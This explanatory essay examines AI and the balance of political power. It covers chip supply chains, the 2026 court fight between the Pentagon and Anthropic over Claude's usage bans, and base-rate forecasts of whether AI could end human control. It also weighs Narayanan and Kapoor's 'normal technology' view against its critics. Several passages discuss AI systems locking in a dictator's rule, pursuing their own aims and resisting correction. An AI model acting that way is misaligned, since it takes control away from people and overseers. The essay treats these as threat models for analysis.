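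Supply chains help the country that leads in AI, but they also make it dependent on others. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The United States has used this concentration to keep the best chips from China since 2022, but it needed Dutch and Japanese help. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide needed, and the two countries soon agreed to a truce. No state can yet produce advanced AI alone. A state that wanted to dominate the world would need the continued cooperation of countries it meant to dominate, at least until machines could rebuild the whole supply chain at home.

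Even a dominant regime can change course when its ruler dies. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began to undo Mao's economic policies within a few years of Mao's death. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that advanced AI could prevent such changes. A ruler could leave AI systems in charge with instructions to pursue his aims, and they could keep many copies of themselves and compare them to detect any change. An institution run this way might last as long as nobody outside could destroy it. That condition is easier to meet inside one country than across the world, so a permanent dictatorship in a single nuclear-armed state seems considerably more likely than a permanent world government.

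### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Dependence on suppliers has already become a political problem within the United States. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of the model, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

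On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He threatened that if they did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that lets the government compel firms to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

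Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
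| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to object were enough |
| Security risk | The government had no real reason to fear sabotage | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to act |
| Effect | Cancelled one designation and permanently barred the wider sanctions | Left the other designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could access its models after delivering them. She also noted that the day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company that the two sides were very close to a deal. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Under her ruling, the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

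The majority in Washington gave more weight to training. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could build its contractual limits into the model, so a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that was open about its restrictions.

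On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

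The government's supporters have a serious point about democracy. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an armed force cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters also elect the president, but not Anthropic's directors. But a limit that a company has trained into a model partly replaces a soldier's conscience. Davidson and his co-authors want models to refuse to help with a coup, while the Washington majority accepted that the Pentagon could treat a model's possible refusal as a security risk. A government could accept refusals of illegal orders only, but somebody would still have to decide in advance which orders were illegal and train the model accordingly.

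Suppliers are also a much weaker check than soldiers were. A president who wanted to misuse a conscript army had to worry about hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom could refuse on the spot. With AI, he has to persuade only a handful of companies, which compete for his contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had ever raised the same concerns.

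## How much should past continuity count in predictions about AI?

No government has ever been able to do without its people, so nobody can count how often governments that can do so treat their people well. Forecasters usually judge a new case by similar past cases, called the reference class. The share of those cases in which an outcome occurred is its base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished the book after eight years.

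The base rate worked well there because textbook projects are common and similar to one another. Few technologies have been as important as AI may become, and those few differ greatly, so a forecaster has to decide which of them to count.

### Electricity or farming?

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) compares AI to other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the digital computer. He expects it to bring broad economic, military and political change, but gradually and at different times in different places. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, he thinks the closest parallels are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

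There is good evidence that general-purpose technologies take effect slowly. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and computing all greatly raised productivity, but that steam and electricity took a long time to do so. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) explains that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. James Watt had been selling his engines since the 1770s.

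Farming changed much more than productivity. Before it, most people lived in small bands that hunted and gathered. Afterwards there were kings, tax collectors, priests and armies. A prediction that the same kinds of political actor would persist would eventually have been wrong, although in the Middle East the first cities appeared roughly six thousand years after the first farms.

Even the pace of change we should expect depends on which past changes we compare AI with. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years in the farming era and has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial era. If a third revolution shortened the doubling time by the same factor, the economy would double about every three months. Two earlier revolutions are far too few to support that extrapolation, but they also give little support to a forecast of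 slow change.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to personal computers and the internet in its continuity with the past fifty years. This is reasonable as a description, but a forecaster who wants a probability still has to decide how much weight to give each comparison.

### From 4% to 29%

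A worked example shows how much depends on that decision. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet and nanotechnology. None of them has ended human control of politics. What does this record imply about the next one?

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it will happen in the next case is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The rule starts by treating every possible rate, from never to always, as equally likely, and then adjusts for the record. With no occurrences in 24 cases, it gives a chance of 1 in 26, or just under 4%.

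That figure includes no evidence about AI in particular. To include such evidence, we convert the probability to odds of 1 to 25. Suppose the evidence is ten times more likely if AI is going to end human control than if it is not. The odds become 10 to 25, and the probability rises to 10 in 35, or about 29%.

The table varies both the reference class and this factor. The 200 inventions are only a round number for comparison.

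| Past cases, none of which ended human control | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 important inventions of every kind | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 24 general-purpose technologies | 4% | 11% | 29% | 80% |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | 25% | 50% | 77% | 97% |

The answers run from almost impossible to almost certain, even though nobody has disputed the historical facts. But a forecaster should not change both the row and the column for the same reason. People usually compare AI with the agricultural revolution because they think AI, unlike electricity, can replace human labour. If they then apply a factor of ten because AI can replace human labour, they have counted the same evidence twice.

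Garfinkel's condition offers a way to combine the reference classes. Suppose AI has a 40% chance, an invented figure, of replacing most human labour. A probability of 25% if it does and 4% if it does not gives about 12% overall. Starting from the 24 technologies and applying a factor of about 3.5 gives the same result, so people who disagree about the reference class mostly disagree about how large that factor should be.

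The 4% is shaky. Laplace's rule probably starts too high, since it would have given the first technology on the list an absurd 50% chance of ending human control. But the estimate may also be too low, because the count had to be zero. If steam had ended human control of politics, people would not now be asking whether AI will. The estimate also depends on what is counted. Farming and writing helped to create states, so a count of technologies that produced new kinds of political actor would not be zero.

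### What would justify a factor of ten?

ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation, accepts in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) that the past two centuries without mass unemployment or social collapse would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike any earlier technology. But it denies that AI is so different, and concludes that strict regulation is unjustified. In the worked example, ITIF would put the factor close to one. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* would put it much higher, because every earlier general-purpose technology helped people to act on the world, whereas AI can do some of the thinking and acting itself.

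The factor is a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose there are 100 worlds in which AI will end human control and 100 in which it never will. If, by 2026, 90 of the first group and 9 of the second have machines that can out-argue champion debaters and do a day's programming unaided, the factor is ten. If the numbers are 90 and 45, the factor is two, and the probability that AI will end human control rises only from 4% to about 7%.

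Most people on both sides would agree that AI is very likely to have such abilities in worlds with a break, since it could hardly take control without them. They disagree about how likely those abilities are in worlds without one. If very capable machines normally remain tools, the abilities of today's AI are weak evidence of a break, however impressive they are.

Seeing AI systems pursue their own aims and resist correction outside a laboratory would be more informative, because it would be much more surprising if AI remained a tool than if it did not. Seeing a government replace most of its soldiers and police with machines and then stop holding elections would be informative for the same reason. Another record on a programming test would add little, because anyone who had noticed the trend would already have expected it.

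### Wars that forecasters did not expect

Conflict researchers have tested how well a simple forecast of continuity performs. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project based in Uppsala and Oslo, invited teams to predict how the number of deaths in armed conflict in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on the usual measures of accuracy. Yet even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in previously peaceful places.

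Both results occur because 87% of the monthly figures for countries in the VIEWS data are zero, as are 99% of those for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Suppose that 100 countries are at peace and two of them go to war in a given year. A forecast of peace everywhere would be right about 98 countries, but it would not help an aid agency decide where to send food.

The entries still contained useful information. PRIO, the Oslo institute that helped run the competition, reports that a combination of all the forecasts did better than the average individual model. Vesco suggests in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that complex models probably detect something real about how conflicts develop, even though researchers cannot yet express it as a theory.

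Conflict models do much of their forecasting by projecting the recent past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such squares.

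For the next competition, VIEWS asked for the probability of each possible number of deaths instead of a single best guess. The change matters because very different dangers can have the same average. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 both average 1.2 deaths, but only the second warrants a warning. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. Two of the simpler models used only each country's own history, so they could not predict a new kind of trend.

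Continuity can be the best single forecast about AI for each of the next thirty years while the chance of a break at some point is still high enough to prepare for. If the chance of a break were 1% a year, it would be about 26% over the thirty years.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Technology sometimes breaks with its past. In a survey published in 2020, the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps ahead of the earlier rate of progress. It found ten events that had clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the George Washington Bridge in 1931.

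The first nuclear weapons were among the most extreme cases, with an increase in energy released per kilogram equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive.

Ten events in 37 trends is not a fair base rate for sudden jumps, since the researchers looked mainly at trends where somebody suspected one. The survey refutes the idea that technology always improves smoothly, but it is much less help in predicting political effects. The George Washington Bridge had a span nearly twice as long as any before it, but its main effect was to make travel to New Jersey easier. The atomic bomb mattered far more, but four years of monopoly gave the United States little control over its rivals. Railways, by contrast, spread gradually over decades and helped enlarge armies by millions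 of men.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest modern defence of continuity. They argue that invention, product development and diffusion each have their own speed limits, so a sudden advance in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

Products lag behind methods when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to show that each version was safe before letting it drive more widely.

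Safety concerns also slow adoption. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Failures like this make hospitals cautious and regulators even more cautious.

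People who adopt a tool may not use it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Firms also have to reorganise their work to get the full benefit, as factories did with electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they explain that these limits lie outside the technology and would remain even if AI learned to improve itself. They were therefore puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 came to agree with them. By their own argument, the strength of a new model is not evidence for or against their forecast, which has to be judged by how quickly people adopt AI and what happens when they do.

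They also expect people to stay in charge. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always gained it through tools. They think people can control very capable systems with audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and that supervising AI will become a large part of many jobs. To test this outlook, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

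Two limits of the essay matter especially for war and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which they think needs separate analysis. They also write that there is "no useful reference class" for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so any probability is a personal guess. This is consistent with using electricity to predict the speed of adoption, because people have adopted new technologies many times, while there has never been an AI catastrophe. But if no past cases are comparable, the past cannot show that the risk is low either.

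The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) separates the argument about AI's economic effects from the argument about misuse. AI affects jobs slowly because firms have to change how they work, but an attacker can use a new model straight away. The danger from attackers depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society has prepared. Slow adoption by firms therefore gives no protection against a terrorist or a hostile intelligence service, and the same reasoning surely applies to a small group planning a coup.

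### Fast adopters and past records

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the original essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, and that the most eager ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction program, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, without waiting for a hospital committee.

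Alexander expects the most important users of AI to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If they use AI to speed up AI research, he argues, the resulting systems could help to overcome the other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that improving a system's design can remove obstacles in the outside world. Alexander agrees with them that progress will be continuous, but he points out that something continuous can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

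Alexander's best historical example is the start of the Covid pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who saw how quickly cases were multiplying and expected a disaster, from "base-raters", who noted that most frightening forecasts fail and that the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right. Alexander admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but in 2020 the growthers had measurements of the spread and a well-understood explanation of how it happened. With AI, we can measure the growth of abilities, but we have no comparable measurements of how they turn into political power.

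*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also objects to judging the size of future changes by the largest one so far. It calls this habit the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who wrote that a man takes the biggest river he has seen for the biggest there is. Many predictions of upheaval have failed, but that isn't enough to dismiss the next one, because some changes have been larger than any before them.

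Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If AI comes from the same process as the 24 earlier technologies, it has a 1 in 25 chance of having the largest effect. If it did, the previous record would be a poor guide to the size of that effect. War sizes, for example, roughly follow a power law, so a war that broke the record for deaths would have about a one in three chance of being more than ten times as deadly as the previous record-holder, provided the population was large enough for that many deaths.

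Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome, so it could be right and still leave the most dangerous possibilities open.

The same essay uses chess to show how predictions of continuity can fail after a long run of success. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued that a person working with a computer would still beat the best computer alone, which was true until about 2013. Someone who bet on the champion every year would have lost only once, but computers have stayed ahead since that loss.

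### Abilities and adoption in late 2026

The latest measurements support each side on its main point. METR, an independent evaluator, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

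Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such tests are weak evidence about real work. The Remote Labor Index was designed to meet that concern by testing AI on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the AI's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

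Businesses have changed much less. About a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used it daily in the third quarter. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. Output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. In May, Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that economic growth looked average and that the pay and number of radiologists were still rising, even though their jobs had seemed vulnerable.

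Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about the economy so far, but adoption has been very uneven and much faster among the users Alexander named. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code. AI-guided strikes have also multiplied in Ukraine. An army at war can test a new weapon on the enemy the same week and has a strong reason to accept mistakes, whereas a hospital can't test new tools that quickly and has no such reason. Narayanan and Kapoor drew their examples mostly from medicine, courts and business, so their timetable is least useful for predicting how quickly AI will be adopted for the uses that matter most in war.

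Recent results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's two tests of human superiority. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money. Their prediction concerned persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had pointed out that people often give to charity anyway, so these results do not quite contradict it. In forecasting, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. On the institute's trend line, the models would match those forecasters by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about teams of experts with good tools, but their position is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

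They have acknowledged the progress in their own newsletter. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Narayanan and his colleagues pointed out that the single prompt Google advertised was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods.

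### What continuity can and cannot predict

How much weight the past deserves depends on the question.

| Question | Weight of past continuity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will most businesses reorganise around AI? | High | Steam and electricity took decades, and adoption in 2026 is still shallow |
| What will governments quarrel about? | High | The same motives have survived every earlier technology |
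| Will plans for quick victory go wrong? | High | Enemies adapt, and equipment fails |
| How soon will armies at war use new AI? | Low | Ukraine and Russia changed within months |
| How large could the biggest effect be? | Low | Past records do not limit future ones |
| Will people stay in charge? | Low | Every earlier machine needed people to direct it |

Continuity is most useful for predicting timing, motives and friction. Someone who relied on it in 2023 would have been right to doubt that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2026, and right to expect both sides in Ukraine to copy each other's drones.

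The last row has a low weight because AI could remove the cause of past continuity in politics, which was that rulers depended on people who could refuse. All 24 technologies on the list left at least some of this dependence in place, so their record shows only what happens while rulers need people. To forecast what happens once rulers no longer need them, it is more useful to ask how close machines are to replacing soldiers and workers than to count how many earlier technologies failed to do so.

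Forecasts that AI will break with the past should be tested as strictly as forecasts of continuity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses a forecast of the years up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's colleagues, wrote in 2021. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as Kokotajlo conceded, mostly wrong about the effects on society. Earlier forecasters of war made the same mistake. A group's success in predicting AI's abilities is therefore a reason to take its timetable for those abilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust its political forecasts.

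### Resilience or pacing

Thompson thinks that most disputes over AI policy are about whether AI is normal. The worked example shows why. Suppose a law would cut the chance of a break by a tenth. Someone who puts that chance at 4% should support the law only if a break would do more than 260 times as much harm as the law costs. For someone who puts it at 29%, the harm need only be 35 times the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because they think the probabilities have no firm basis. Alexander replies that people have to act on their best guess, and that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

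Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Examples include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, and checking synthetic DNA orders. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly and become steadily more intrusive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, also puts resilience at the centre of national AI strategy, as a way to compete with other countries.

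Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to control the pace as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators at the leading companies. Under his plan, the government could block training it considered too risky, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

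Like Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules and outside audits, but they would object to his proposal for a power to block training. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Amodei's proposal has the first two features but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it.

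A wait of 60 to 90 days is short for legislation but long for AI research. At the rate of progress METR measures, it is more than half of one doubling time. If rivals are only a few months behind, a company that waited alone could lose much of its lead, so the rule would work best if foreign companies followed it too. The delay gives testers time to find a dangerous flaw before the model has helped to design its successor, which is valuable only if AI research is accelerating itself.

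*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist and Khan, responds to a letter in which AI company employees asked governments to help set the pace of development. Fist and Khan found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but were unsure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They concluded that some preparation was still justified, and looked for measures that would make sense however fast or dangerous the change turned out to be.

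The hardest choice is whether to release models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour release because competition stops a few companies or officials from controlling AI, though they admit that release might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Someone worried about a coup by a small group might agree with them even while expecting AI to break with past patterns. Someone worried about AI systems with aims of their own would probably want fewer copies to exist. Releasing a model is harder to reverse than passing a law, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. This is a reason to delay the most capable releases while testing continues. A government may also be slow to give up control over who builds AI, so any power to block training should expire unless Congress renews it.
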